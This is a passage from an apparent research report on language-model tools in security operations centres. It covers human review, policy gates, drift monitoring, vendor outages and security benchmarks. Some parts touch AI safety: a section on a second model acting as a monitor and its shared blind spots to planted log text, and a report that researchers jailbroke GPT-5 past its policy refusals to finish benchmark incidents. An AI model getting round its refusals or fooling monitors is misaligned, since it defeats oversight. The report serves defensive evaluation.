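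In the next experiment, analysts edited 75 of the model's drafts. They reported correcting factual errors in 59% of the drafts, and the median edit changed 27% of the text. Editing took 250 seconds on average, compared with 310 for writing from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant. Two other analysts then compared the edited summaries with the original human ones. They preferred the edited version in 77% of 150 comparisons and the original in 11%.

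Experienced people can therefore turn an unreliable draft into a good summary. The study doesn't show how many errors the editors left in, because the last comparison measured preference rather than accuracy. The edited summaries were also longer than the originals, and the editors weren't handling a live incident at the same time. Kramer et al. warn that tired analysts may let fabrications through, and suggest that colleagues regularly check a sample.

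Some analysts found the fact-checking tiring, and one said that correcting an invented account took longer than writing a new one. Another valued writing summaries because it made them confirm that the investigation had answered its original questions. A SOC that has a model write the draft may lose this check even if the draft is accurate.

Reviewers may also stay more alert when asked to edit a text than when asked to approve one. Google's analysts had to produce an edited text and describe their changes, whereas Microsoft's only had to choose between two labels. No experiment has compared the two kinds of review directly, and the emails and summaries differ in too many other ways for us to tell whether the kind of review made a difference.

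### Advice on difficult tasks

People most need a tool's help on hard cases, where they are also least able to check its output. Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025), in *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, gave the same security tasks to two groups of master's students. Eleven students worked without a language model, and ten could use any model. The students with a model did better on the easy and medium tasks. For example, 88% of them correctly identified a legitimate email, compared with 18% of the others.

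In a study by Pekaric and colleagues, several students who used a model chose wrong answers to a hard question about which defence suits a threat. The researchers suggest that the model's advice misled these students, but they infer this from the answers, not from a record of the advice. Students with and without the model did well on other hard questions. The researchers call the study exploratory and say it can't establish causes, so it is weak evidence that people in general follow bad advice on hard tasks.

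The students who used a model also gave more similar answers. When matching four defences to four kinds of threat, they all agreed on two matches, while those who worked alone disagreed on every defence. Similar answers are good if the model is right, but a SOC that asks a second analyst to confirm a difficult verdict gains little if both analysts consult the same model.

Tariq (2025), in *Bridging Expertise Gaps*, found clearer benefits among 58 participants. Working with a model led to fewer false alarms in a phishing task and fewer missed attacks in an intrusion-detection task, and some of the improvement remained when participants later worked alone. They relied on the model more in the more complex task, and how certain it sounded affected how much they trusted it. A confident tone could therefore do the most harm during an unfamiliar attack, when the model is more likely to be wrong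 and the analyst has little basis for disagreeing.

### How practitioners use and check the tools

The Reddit posts that Nath and colleagues collected show that many practitioners value these tools but don't trust them to work alone. Opinions were positive in 54 of the 64 cases about efficiency, but negative in 55 of the 58 about reliability and 41 of the 47 about autonomy. Only five posts described fully autonomous responses. In one of them, a self-identified chief information security officer described a system that could disconnect computers and disable suspicious accounts by itself.

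For some posters, checking the tool's output reduced its benefit. One poster's team spent nearly four times as much effort correcting its tool as handling incidents. Another poster reported that a tool had cut average triage time from about 45 minutes to less than two, but the poster didn't allow it to take any action. A third let a model handle frequent, low-impact alerts and pass only unusual ones to a person. These accounts are useful examples of working arrangements, but the counts are a poor measure of professional opinion because people choose whether to post.

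CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study* (2025) describes a ten-month trial at the security company eSentire in which 45 analysts asked ChatGPT-4 more than 3,000 questions, or only about 1.5 per analyst per week. Most were for routine, low-risk tasks such as interpreting technical data. *Non-Disruptive Disruption*, by Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues, summarises what appears to be the same trial and adds that analysts used the model mainly to make sense of information rather than to reach final decisions. It also cites a study of a tool that explained its own verdicts. Analysts hardly used the tool, and it didn't make them more accurate, so a written justification next to each verdict doesn't guarantee a better review.

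### Fixed rules outside the model

A policy gate limits what the model may decide, and the limit does not depend on a person paying attention. In Canale's final design, rare and severe signals go straight to analysts. Alerts with a risk score of at least 0.9 also go to them directly. Conventional software calculates this score on a scale from 0 to 1. The model judges the remaining alerts and can close only those it labels "benign" with a stated confidence of at least 0.9, while the rest go to a person.

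In three simulated two-day periods, the limits on closing alerts stopped the model from removing four attacks from view, but added 2.5 false alarms a day. Applying the risk limit before calling the model, rather than afterwards, reduced the number of calls by 19% without changing any decisions.

These rules aren't subject to fatigue or persuasion, but they can still rely on bad information. The model's stated confidence, for example, is a weak safeguard, since Canale's fine-tuned models output 0.9 every time. Rules work better when they use facts that neither the model nor an attacker controls, such as which machine is involved or whether its logs have arrived.

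As Antipov points out, an agent can't know whether a suspicious program contacted an outside server if the network log never arrived. A gate could also require a person to review any dismissal for which the searches found nothing. In Tsegai and colleagues' test, this rule would have caught 211 missed attack alerts across the five simple agents and added 937 false alarms, or about 4.4 for each attack alert caught. Attacks are much rarer in a real SOC, so the ratio would be far worse there. The rule would make most sense for important machines, or after a second search also found nothing.

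Organisations can also require a recommendation to be checked before anyone acts on it. *Structured but Fragile* (2026), a study of models' security decisions, warns that models may recommend well-known protections over the ones that best suit a particular system. It recommends comparing their advice with the results of formal or optimisation methods. This is practical for choosing defences on a mapped network, but these methods cannot determine whether a 3 a.m. login was legitimate.

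### Limiting authority by consequence and reversibility

Antipov would let AI investigate independently within set limits, but would set tighter limits on its power to block systems, remove people's access or close investigations. This is because an unnecessary search does little harm, whereas disconnecting the wrong server can stop a company's sales.

Let *p* be the probability that an alert comes from an attack, *S* the harm avoided by acting now instead of waiting for a person, and *D* the damage if the action is wrong. Acting automatically makes sense when *pS* > (1 − *p*)*D*, or equivalently when *p* > *D*/(*D* + *S*).

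Suppose wrongly disconnecting an employee's laptop costs $200 in lost work, and acting immediately during a real attack saves $2,000. The tool should then disconnect the laptop if the probability of an attack is above about 9%. If disconnecting a payment system by mistake costs $200,000 and acting immediately saves $20,000, the threshold is about 91%. A single threshold for both actions would be too strict for the laptop or too loose for the payment system.

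Reversibility lowers *D* because the damage stops once someone undoes the action, but someone has to notice the mistake first. In practice, closing an alert can therefore be less reversible than disconnecting a computer. An employee whose laptop loses its connection will probably complain within minutes. Nobody complains about a wrongly closed alert, so the mistake may last for weeks even though reopening the alert takes one click.

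A SOC could apply these principles roughly as follows:

| Action | Harm if wrong | When someone is likely to notice | Reasonable authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search logs or add a comment | Wasted time | During the investigation | Automatic |
| Escalate an alert | A false alarm | When an analyst investigates | Automatic, with a limit on volume |
| Disconnect an employee's laptop | A few hours of lost work | Within minutes | Automatic when the evidence is strong, with a quick way to undo it |
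| Disconnect a payment system | A costly outage | Within minutes | Human approval |
| Delete files from a server | Lost data and evidence | Possibly too late | Human approval after a backup |
| Close an alert | A missed attack | Weeks later, if ever | Automatic only for kinds of alert with a measured, acceptable missed-attack rate |

The organisation needs to know what its machines do before it can use such a table. Antipov points out that safely disconnecting a machine requires knowing its purpose, who is responsible for it, which systems depend on it and what happens if it stops. If the inventory lists the payment server as an ordinary computer, the gate will give the tool permission it should not have.

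### Automatic containment compared with human review

Canale also tested what happens when a tool acts on its verdicts without waiting for an analyst. In his simulated company, he compared automatic containment with human review of every alert:

| | Automatic containment | Human review of every alert |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks contained | 17 | 32 |
| Median time to containment | 8.9 minutes | 28.7 minutes |
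| Human reviews per day | 6 | 76 |

Automatic containment was about 20 minutes faster at the median and needed far less of the analysts' time, but it stopped only about half as many attacks. The two medians cover different sets of attacks, so the tool may have been faster partly because it acted only on the clearer cases. Each day, it took 16 automatic actions, 2 of them against harmless activity.

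An error rate of one in eight might be acceptable for laptops but would be alarming for payment systems. The rate would also be much higher in a real company, where attacks are rarer than the roughly 49 a day in Canale's simulation. If attacks were 100 times rarer and harmless activity stayed the same, the tool would still take about two wrong actions a day, but only about one correct action a week.

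The comparison may also overstate how well human review works. No real analysts took part, so it didn't test whether 76 reviews a day would tire them or make them too ready to agree with the tool. By Kohgadai's figures, investigating even a false alarm takes 75 minutes, so a real team could well take longer than 28.7 minutes. Canale recommends automatic action only behind a policy gate, and only for a narrow set of high-confidence cases in which a mistake would have little effect. His results support this recommendation more than full automation or approval of every step.

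The two approaches can also work together. A tool could immediately disconnect a laptop when the evidence is strong, then prompt an analyst to confirm or reverse the decision within half an hour. This keeps most of the gain in speed and limits the damage from a mistake, provided the analyst actually reviews the decision. Attacks that the tool fails to recognise would still need ordinary human review.

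### Whether human review can keep pace

The main objection to human review is that there are too many alerts and attackers move too quickly. Antipov (2026), in *Один ИИ взламывает, второй расследует, третий чинит*, cites a February 2026 survey by Vectra AI in which 1,450 security specialists reported an average of nearly 3,000 alerts a day, 63% of which received no attention. These figures are self-reported, and Antipov notes that Vectra AI sells detection tools. He also reports that Microsoft's triage agent already handles about 80% of the alerts from the company's Defender security software.

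Supporters of more automation can also point to Microsoft's trial. If reviewers accept nearly half of the tool's false "harmless" verdicts, requiring their approval adds delay and cost but protects less than managers may expect. The requirement may even increase risk if managers give the tool more authority because they believe someone is checking it.

*Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a position paper, accepts that current forms of review overburden people, but argues for making their participation more efficient instead of removing it. It compares the problem to browser security certificate warnings in the 2000s, which the vast majority of users ignored. Some people wanted to abolish the warnings, but the paper sees their failure as a reason to design better ones. It also argues that using one language model to guard another doesn't become safe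 just because both improve.

The volume of alerts is a convincing reason not to review every verdict, but it doesn't justify giving the tool unlimited authority. A SOC can still choose which decisions get a person's full attention. Ten careful reviews of alerts about important servers probably protect it better than 500 quick approvals. The SOC will also need to audit a sample of the unreviewed dismissals later to find out what the tool missed.

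The speed of attacks is a reason to contain them quickly, but not to dismiss alerts quickly. Closing an alert in ten seconds doesn't stop an attacker, although it may free an analyst to investigate something else. The need for speed therefore supports automatic action mostly when a 20-minute delay matters and mistakes are easy to undo.

Review could also improve if analysts judged the evidence before seeing the tool's verdict. Microsoft's results suggest that they would miss fewer attacks but raise more false alarms. This would be too slow for every alert, but reasonable for a small number of high-risk dismissals. Nobody appears to have tested this in a working SOC.

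Automation may eventually make good reviewers harder to find. Many posters in Nath and colleagues' study expected models to take over entry-level work, leaving people to supervise them. The researchers point out that analysts learn to supervise by handling routine cases, the work the tools are replacing. To preserve that training, junior analysts could judge some routine alerts without seeing the tool's verdict. This would take time, but they would gain experience, and the SOC would get independent judgements to compare with the tool's.

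## Monitoring outputs and coping with change and failure

An AI security tool that works well at first may do worse later, because attackers change their methods, the organisation changes its systems and the supplier changes the model. People who review one verdict at a time can easily overlook a gradual decline. Monitoring means measuring the tool's performance over time, so that the SOC can notice a decline and respond.

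### What a SOC can monitor

Verdicts are the easiest output to monitor. If a tool normally dismisses 90% of the alerts about failed logins and one week dismisses 99%, someone should find out why. But watching for changes like this won't reveal that a tool has missed one attack in ten since its first day, because its figures will be steady.

Elastic's test records the model's tool calls, their results and the time taken. It counts errors and timeouts separately from the quality of the answers, since a model that gives excellent answers when it works may still fail a third of the time. A SOC can keep the same records in live use. A rise in searches that return nothing may mean that a log source has stopped sending data, which is dangerous if the tool tends to dismiss alerts after empty searches. Software can also count how often the tool cites log entries that don't exist.

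A chart of the tool's stated confidence would immediately have shown that Canale's fine-tuned models always reported 0.9. A sudden shift in confidence suggests that something has changed, but doesn't show whether the verdicts have become worse. The rate at which analysts override the tool is just as ambiguous, because a fall may mean that the tool has improved or that tired analysts have stopped checking it.

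The strongest evidence of how well the tool works comes from intrusions discovered later. When a customer, the police or another detection system reveals an intrusion, the SOC can check how the tool handled the alerts from it. This evidence may arrive months late, though, and it covers only attacks that someone eventually noticed.

Thresholds also need monitoring, because they can become outdated while the usual quality score, which measures ranking, still looks good. Canale trained a conventional malware classifier on three months of samples and tested it on the next eleven. It still ranked malicious files above harmless ones almost perfectly, but the threshold meant to flag 0.1% of harmless files flagged 0.35% in one month and 0.62% in another. He recommends monitoring how many alerts a threshold produces instead of relying on the ranking score.

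### Official work on monitoring deployed AI

NIST's main study of the subject, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, March 2026), drew on 87 papers and three workshops with more than 250 participants. It found wide agreement that monitoring is necessary, but few established methods for doing it.

They divide monitoring into six questions: whether the system still works as intended, whether the service stays available, how people interact with it, whether it withstands attack and misuse, whether it complies with the rules, and what wider effects it has. For a SOC, the first is the hardest to answer because it depends on knowing which alerts came from real attacks. Research cited by Rao and colleagues describes this knowledge as often delayed, costly or unavailable.

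Workshop participants also raised practical questions, such as how often to monitor, who is responsible and what to do when a measurement looks wrong, but the study does not settle them. A reasonable rule for a SOC is to recheck its tool at fixed intervals and after any change to the model, the prompt, the detection rules or the log sources. Before the first bad result occurs, the SOC should name someone with the authority to restrict the tool.

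Participants warned that organisations tend to measure what is easy to measure, and that a measure becomes less useful once people work towards it. Both could happen in a SOC, where time saved is easier to count than missed attacks, and analysts may stop overriding the AI if managers reward a low override rate. The study reports practitioners' views of AI systems in general and doesn't test any monitoring method, so it is better evidence of the problems than of solutions.

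### Sampling dismissed alerts

If nobody reviews dismissed alerts, missed attacks remain invisible. Suppose that a fraction *q* of the dismissed alerts came from attacks, and that the SOC reviews *n* of them at random. If the reviewers make no mistakes, the chance of finding at least one missed attack is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance, *n* has to be about 3/*q*:

| Missed attacks among dismissed alerts | Reviews for a 95% chance of finding one | Time at 30 reviews a day |
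|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 299 | 10 days |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2,995 | 100 days |
| 1 in 10,000 | 29,956 | 2.7 years |

Thirty reviews a day would cover 1% of the alerts in a SOC that receives 3,000 a day. They would take just over four hours a day if each took 8.5 minutes, the time Banstola and colleagues measured for tickets handled with an agent's help. They would take more than 37 hours a day at Kohgadai's figure of 75 minutes each.

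The lower rows of the table are the realistic ones. If 10 alerts in 10,000 come from attacks, and a tool misses half of those and escalates 2% of the harmless alerts, about one dismissal in 1,960 is a missed attack. For a 95% chance of finding even one, the SOC would need to review nearly 5,900 randomly chosen dismissals, which would take six and a half months at 30 a day. A tool that misses half of all attacks could therefore pass this kind of audit for months.

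A sample without errors is weak reassurance. If reviewers check 300 dismissed alerts and find no errors, the error rate is probably below 1%. But with 3,000 dismissals a day, a 1% error rate would still mean 30 missed attack alerts a day.

Reviewers make mistakes too. If they caught the attacks the tool missed at the rates in Microsoft's phishing trial, the 2,995 reviews in the table would have to rise to about 5,550 with the tool's verdict on screen, or about 3,600 without it. Reviewers should therefore not see the verdict before making their own judgment.

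A SOC can find missed attacks faster by concentrating its reviews on riskier dismissals, such as those involving important machines, investigations whose searches found nothing, or alerts whose evidence outsiders wrote. Suppose that one dismissal in 1,000 is a missed attack and that half of these are in the riskiest tenth of dismissals. Reviewing 598 dismissals from that tenth would give a 95% chance of finding at least one missed attack. The SOC still needs to review a smaller random sample of the rest, because it judges risk by the attacks it already expects.

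Replaying known attacks measures recall directly. Ten replayed attacks a night give about 300 results a month, enough to notice a rise in the missed-attack rate from 10% to 20%. Canale used simulated attacks as a nightly regression test to detect drops in performance. On a newly generated period, every main measure stayed within three standard deviations of its reference value, so a large drop would probably stand out. This method covers only attacks the team knows how to simulate, and real intruders may behave differently.

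### Using a second model as the monitor

Few SOCs have time for thousands of reviews, so using a second language model to do them looks attractive. Rao and colleagues note the concern that people may be unable to keep up with AI systems, but they leave open how to combine automated checks with human ones.

Judging test results is easier for a model than monitoring live verdicts. In Elastic's test, the judge, which can be a person or a language model, compares the answers with an answer key, but a live monitor has no key. If the monitor reads the same log entries as the model it checks, it also reads the same planted text and is missing the same records.

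Even a fairly good monitor would flag many more correct dismissals than missed attacks, because missed attacks are so rare. Suppose it catches half of the missed attacks and wrongly flags 1% of the correct dismissals. With one missed attack among 9,800 dismissals, it would wrongly flag about 98 dismissals and have a 50% chance of catching the attack. Analysts would investigate roughly 200 correct dismissals for each attack they found, which would take about 245 hours at Kohgadai's average time per investigation.

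Catching half may be optimistic, since the judging agent in Tsegai and colleagues' system caught no attack that the first agent had missed. Both agents ran on the same model, so a monitor from another developer might do better, particularly if it can consult records that the first tool didn't use. A second model is probably most useful for narrower checks, such as whether a cited log entry supports the claim beside it, because an analyst can quickly verify any objection the model raises.

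### Unfamiliar attacks

Canale used a simulation to test how well his design detected unfamiliar attacks. He tuned the detection rules when the simulation had 16 types of attack, then added ten held-out types that he had not used in the tuning. His final design detected 113 of 128 attacks of the familiar types (88%) but only 14 of 81 attacks of the held-out types (17%).

The tuned detection rules caused this gap. The language model judged only the alerts that the conventional software had already raised. In these runs, the software detected the same number of attacks with or without the model. In a separate test, the tuned rules alone caught 85% of the familiar attacks and 22% of the unfamiliar ones. A version that also linked related people, devices and services caught 97% and 30%.

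A better language model would therefore not have caught the 67 unfamiliar attacks that this design missed. Reviewing a sample of dismissed alerts wouldn't have revealed them either, because they raised no alerts. A SOC has to look for such gaps in detection with threat hunting or simulated attacks.

When an unfamiliar attack does raise an alert, the model may misjudge it. When Canale left the ten later attack types out of his small open model's training, the model wrongly closed 36% of the alerts about them, compared with 11% for familiar attacks. Further training with rewards raised the 36% to between 43% and 86%, depending on the run, while a second round of training on labelled examples in place of the reward training cut it to 13%. A SOC that trains its own model therefore needs to test each new version on attack types left out of its training, even if its results on familiar attacks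 have improved.

Some detection failures are easy to fix once someone has found them. The conventional software had missed large thefts of data that were visible in only one log. After Canale added a record of the normal volume for each account, database table and hour of the day, the software detected 29 of 39 such cases with no extra false alarms. He added this record after seeing what the software had missed, so the result is no evidence that it would catch a new kind of attack.

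### Growing volume

Canale also multiplied the simulated company's people and traffic by ten but kept the limit at ten false alarms a day. The recall of one of his designs, which contained no language model, fell from 0.62 to 0.32.

The ranking of alerts caused the fall. The software gives each alert a risk score, and analysts start with the highest. With ten times as much harmless activity, more false alarms got high scores, so analysts ran out of time before reaching some real attacks. The cost per million events stayed about the same, at less than $0.0003, so computing power was not the problem.

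The fixed limit makes this a severe test. A company that grows from 200 to 2,000 people would normally hire more analysts, and recall would probably fall much less if the team could handle 100 false alarms a day. The result best describes a SOC whose workload grows faster than its staff. A language model that removes false alarms might help such a SOC, but more alerts would also give it more chances to make mistakes.

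### A changed model

A SOC may change its model because the supplier retires the old one, because a new one is cheaper, or because sensitive logs have to stay inside the organisation. Canale tested the effect by swapping the model in his final design and leaving everything else the same. Over three simulated two-day periods, 25 attacks depended on the model's verdict:

| Model | Missed, of those 25 attacks | False alarms per day | Share of all attacks that reached analysts |
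|---|---|---|---|
| No model | – | 17.8 | 61% |
| Gemini 4 | 0 | 5.8 | 61% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 1 | 11.1 | 60% |
| Small open model, one round of training | 15 | 2.2 | 54% |
| The same, then trained with rewards | 4 | 7.5 | 59% |
| Small open model, two rounds of training | 0 | 10.2 | 61% |

The model that missed the most attacks also raised the fewest false alarms. A SOC that monitored only false alarms and workload would have mistaken the switch to this model for an improvement.

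The policy gate limited the damage because it sent most of the detected attacks to analysts regardless of the model's output. In a tool where the model assesses every alert, the same switch could have kept far more attacks from reaching analysts.

A SOC also needs to recheck each task separately after a change. Elastic found that model rankings depend on the task, so a model that is excellent at threat hunting may be mediocre at multi-step response. Some suppliers let customers stay on a fixed version of a model, which gives the SOC time to test the next one, but only until the supplier withdraws the old version.

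### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

A supplier's model can also become unavailable without warning. On 12 June 2026, the US government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's two most advanced models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern Time. Because the order took effect immediately and Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, it cut off every user of both models, as its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains. Anthropic's other models remained available.

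The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and access returned in stages from 1 July. McCann (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*, reports that Anthropic's own services came first, with the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms to follow. Mythos 5 returned only for selected US organisations that the government had approved, according to AP's *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (2026).

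The best figures on what users did come from *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study of OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to models from many suppliers. Anthropic's share of weekly traffic fell from 20.7% in the week of Fable 5's release to 17.6% in late June. Over the same period, the share of GLM, a family of models from the Chinese company Z.ai, rose from zero to 6.7%. The study concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

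These figures are weaker evidence of a mass departure than they seem. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June at about a tenth of Fable 5's price, so it would probably have attracted users anyway. The starting figure of zero seems to leave out the older GLM-5.1, which already handled nearly 2% of the traffic. Anthropic's share had also been only 19.1% in the week before Fable 5 appeared, and its late June traffic of 5.63 trillion tokens a week was higher than the roughly 4.6 trillion of that earlier week. Some users probably moved to GLM, but Anthropic's remaining models kept a large share of the traffic.

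The data do not identify security teams. Stan (2026), in *100 cyber experts say Fable 5 ban hurts defenders*, reports on an open letter in which about 100 security professionals said that the ban had taken the best models from defenders. Their opinion deserves weight, but it doesn't measure missed attacks or delayed investigations. A writer at ServeTheHome described a software development project that stopped because Anthropic's older Opus models were much less accurate at it. Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the ban, so few SOCs can have come to depend on it. Losing a model after a year of use would test a SOC much more severely.

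According to *Quantitative Analysis*, Fable 5 returned with a weekly usage cap and automatically passed coding and debugging tasks to the older Opus 4.8. A security team that used Fable 5 to review code would therefore have had to treat its return as another change of model.

In response to the episode, Forrester's *Total Recall* advises organisations to list every workflow that depends on a single model, build software that can redirect requests to another supplier, and test the substitute before they need it. A second supplier helps only if the same event is unlikely to stop both. AP reports that in the same month OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 Sol to government-approved customers at the administration's request.

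Forrester also suggests using suppliers in other regions and models that run on an organisation's own computers. Nobody can switch off a local model from outside, but keeping one ready is expensive. Canale estimates that reserving a suitable chip cost about $190 over two days, compared with about $2 for calls to Gemini 4. A small local model may also miss many more attacks than the one it replaces, as Canale found when he swapped models.

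### Working without the model

If no tested substitute is ready, a SOC has four basic choices. The examples assume 3,000 alerts a day and ten analysts, who could investigate about 64 alerts a day at Kohgadai's average:

| Choice | Advantage | Cost | When it makes sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queue alerts until the model returns | The SOC loses no alerts | Attacks continue while the alerts wait | Outages of minutes, or perhaps an hour |
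| Drop alerts that exceed capacity | The remaining alerts get prompt attention | Any attacks among the dropped alerts go unseen | Alerts that have rarely revealed an attack |
| Escalate everything | The tool dismisses nothing | Analysts reach only about 2% of the alerts | A few especially important machines |
| Return to fixed rules | Behaviour is predictable | More false alarms, and poor detection of unfamiliar attacks | Long outages, if the rules are up to date |

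A queue becomes unmanageable in a long outage. After 19 days, it would hold 57,000 alerts. If the restored tool could process 6,000 a day, half of that capacity would go to new alerts and the backlog would take another 19 days to clear. The SOC should process new alerts first, because it may still be able to stop the attacks behind them.

Canale tested similar choices when event traffic exceeded what his conventional detection software could process. Queueing events lost no attacks but delayed detection by hours or even days, while dropping events kept the delay to about a minute but lost attacks. He also tried discarding only one group of logs, which made up 14% of events and was almost useless for detection. This preserved recall, but delays still grew once the remaining traffic exceeded capacity. A SOC can therefore free some capacity with little effect on detection if it identifies the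 logs that rarely help before an overload.

Fixed rules were a good fallback in his final design. Without any model, the same share of attacks reached analysts, who received 12 more false alarms a day. At 75 minutes each, those alarms add 15 hours of work a day, enough for about two extra analysts. The increase was this small because the earlier software had already combined and ranked the evidence. A SOC that stops maintaining its rules after buying an AI security tool may lose this fallback.

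Losing logs can do more harm than losing the model. When Canale removed the logs of program activity on the company's servers, the recall of one design without a language model fell from 0.72 to 0.28. When he removed the inventory that links devices to their owners, false alarms rose by 64%. A substitute model cannot recover evidence that never arrived, so a SOC needs an alert for when a log source stops sending data.

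## Testing before relying on the tool

A SOC learns slowly, if at all, about the attacks a tool misses once it is in use, so most of the evidence for relying on the tool has to come from tests done before its verdicts take effect. Public benchmarks, standard tests anyone can run on different models, can help a buyer narrow the choice of model, but they cannot show that a particular product is safe to use on a particular company's alerts.

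### What a test has to resemble

A test shows how well the tool will perform in daily work only if the test resembles that work. In the test, the tool has to make the same kind of decision from the same kind of data, with the same model version and access to the same software. Attacks also have to make up about the same share of cases as in daily work, or the tester has to correct for the difference.

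Search tools can greatly improve a model's accuracy. In *CTIConnect*, Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on threat-intelligence questions. Some required linking an entry in one public catalogue to one in another, such as a CVE identifier to the general type of weakness behind it. The models averaged 4.5% when they answered from memory and about 65% with an ordinary search of the catalogues. They reached 97% with a search that first rewrote the question in the catalogue's own vocabulary.

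A search can also make answers worse. When GPT-5 had to name the attack techniques described in a report, it scored 0.83 without a search, 0.74 with the ordinary search and 0.90 with the tailored one. The ordinary search lowered the score because wrongly retrieved entries ended up in the answers. A vendor's score for its underlying model is therefore weak evidence of how well a product that searches differently will perform.

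Unfamiliar data can cause false alarms even when it is harmless. Canale trained a neural network to recognise malware in a collection of 184,103 Windows programs. The network flagged as malware 0.09% of harmless programs built with development tools included in its training, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools left out of it. It had partly learned to recognise how a program was built rather than whether it was malicious. A test on the vendor's own machines could miss a similar weakness in a triage tool.

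The share of attacks among the test alerts matters most for precision. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel*, Jajodia, Sultana and colleagues (2026) assembled 135 test alerts, 55 of them from attacks. A tool's precision would be far higher on that set than in a SOC, where attacks are much rarer. Its missed-attack rate would be the same in both, provided the attacks were equally hard to recognise.

### What models have to do in the public benchmarks

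*CyberSOCEval* (Deason, Bali and colleagues, 2025), from Meta and the security company CrowdStrike, tests models with 609 multiple-choice questions about records of malware running on an isolated computer and 588 about threat reports. Several options can be right, and a model gets credit only for choosing all of them and no others. The models tested, which predate GPT-5, scored 23–34% on the malware questions and 43–53% on the reports, compared with about 0.6% and 1.7% for random guessing. These scores understate how much the models got right, because a model that found two of three correct options got no credit.

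The malware scores have also changed since publication. Cyber Security News gave the original range as 15–28%. Microsoft researchers then reported a bug in the benchmark's code, and Deason and colleagues published corrected results in October 2025. Someone who compared the old article with a newer score could mistake the correction for an improvement in the models.

*ExCyTIn-Bench* (Wu, Velazco and colleagues, 2025) requires a model to search logs for its answers. The logs fill 57 tables and come from eight simulated attacks on a fictional company. Each of the 589 questions starts from one alert and asks for a fact from elsewhere in the same attack, such as an account the intruder used. The model queries the tables until it answers or runs out of steps.

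A right answer earns 1 point. A wrong answer can still earn 0.4 if it contains the finding one step before the solution, 0.16 for the step before that, and so on. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest average, 0.606, followed by GPT-5.1 with 0.582. The older GPT-4o scored 0.293. Because the averages include partial credit, they don't show the share of questions answered correctly. On a long question, an agent could earn almost 0.67 points by adding up these partial credits without finding the answer.

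Jajodia and colleagues' benchmark, SIABench, gives models the evidence as a file, such as a recording of network traffic, along with programs for analysing it. One part has 25 incidents with 229 questions, and the other has the 135 alerts. The best of 11 models answered every question correctly in only eight of the 25 incidents. This measure is strict because each incident has about nine questions, so a model that answered 88% of all questions correctly, with independent errors, would fully solve only about a third of the incidents.

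GPT-5's results on SIABench need particular care because the model triggered policy-violation errors, and the researchers used a jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals, to make it complete the incidents. A SOC would presumably not use a jailbreak, so it might find that the model leaves some investigations unfinished.

Tsegai and colleagues tested their agents on ALERT-BENCH, a set of 1,247 alerts. It comes closest to real triage, because the agent receives only the alert and has to decide what to search for. But its sample is weak, because two detection rules about web-server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. A program that escalated every alert from those two rules and dismissed the rest would have raised no false alarms and missed 2.2% of the attack alerts, compared with 3.1% for the researchers' redesigned system.

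Nobody could have chosen those two rules without seeing the answers, and on another network the same errors might usually be harmless. But the comparison shows that a tool can score high on this sample without investigating well. Any test of a triage tool should compare it with a few lines of ordinary code.

Elastic tests models inside its own product, which makes the results unusually relevant to its customers. The main suite has 21 requests, three for each of seven kinds of work. In a second test, the model sorts about 95 alerts from eight intrusions into separate attacks, and in a third it translates 52 detection rules from another company's format. The alert-analysis requests all concern a real attack, so they do not test how well a model recognises harmless alerts.

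| Benchmark | What the model receives | What it has to do | Best result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberSOCEval | A malware record or threat report | Choose all the correct options | 34% on malware, 53% on reports |
| CTIConnect | A question, with or without a search | Link, identify or combine threat intelligence | GPT-5: 81.4% on 691 questions, 77.9% on all 1,860 |
| ExCyTIn-Bench | An alert and 57 searchable tables | Find a stated fact about an attack | Claude Opus 4.5: 0.606 |
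| SIABench | An incident or alert with its evidence file | Answer linked questions, or judge the alert | 8 of 25 incidents fully solved |
| ALERT-BENCH | An alert and a searchable SIEM | Dismiss or escalate | 3.1% of attack alerts missed |
| Elastic's suite | Requests in a working product | Investigate, write rules and respond | Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5: 9.24 out of 10 |

Of these results, only Elastic's cover the models of late 2026. *Unconstrained CTI-REALM with Open-Weights* (2026) gives recent scores for a related task, turning threat intelligence into detection rules. GLM-5.3-flash scored highest, at 0.74, while the larger GLM-5.3 scored 0.70 and Claude Opus 5 scored 0.69. In Elastic's overall ranking, Claude Opus 5 is far ahead of GLM-5.3, by 9.24 to 6.78, but both got 9 for writing detection rules, so the two tests agree fairly well on similar work.

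### Knowing, investigating and deciding

In a multiple-choice test, someone has already chosen the relevant document, asked a useful question and included the right answer among the options. The model needs security knowledge and careful reading, but it does not have to detect that a log is missing or determine which machine to examine next.

An investigation question requires the model to search, but its wording also reveals that there is something to find. For example, asking which address probed a server for open connections implies that probing took place. Jajodia and colleagues rewrote such questions to ask whether there was any evidence of probing and, if so, where it came from. The rewritten questions are closer to an analyst's work, but they still suggest what to look for.

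An agent that triages alerts must also consider whether there was an attack at all. Most alerts are harmless, and the agent has to judge when it has searched enough to dismiss one. An agent could answer every question about real attacks correctly and still be useless for triage because it never dismisses an alert, while another that knows a great deal about attacks might close an alert after one failed search.

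Results on one ability are a poor guide to the others. The survey *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026) describes CyberThreat-Eval, a benchmark that covers an analyst's work from start to finish. The models were adequate at judging whether 488 articles were relevant. They did worse at following leads across web pages, and none reached an acceptable standard when writing up who was behind a complex attack. The survey contrasts this with a study in which GPT-4o outperformed human experts on structured knowledge questions. Chona and colleagues likewise contrast models' strong results on prepared questions with their very weak results in threat hunting.

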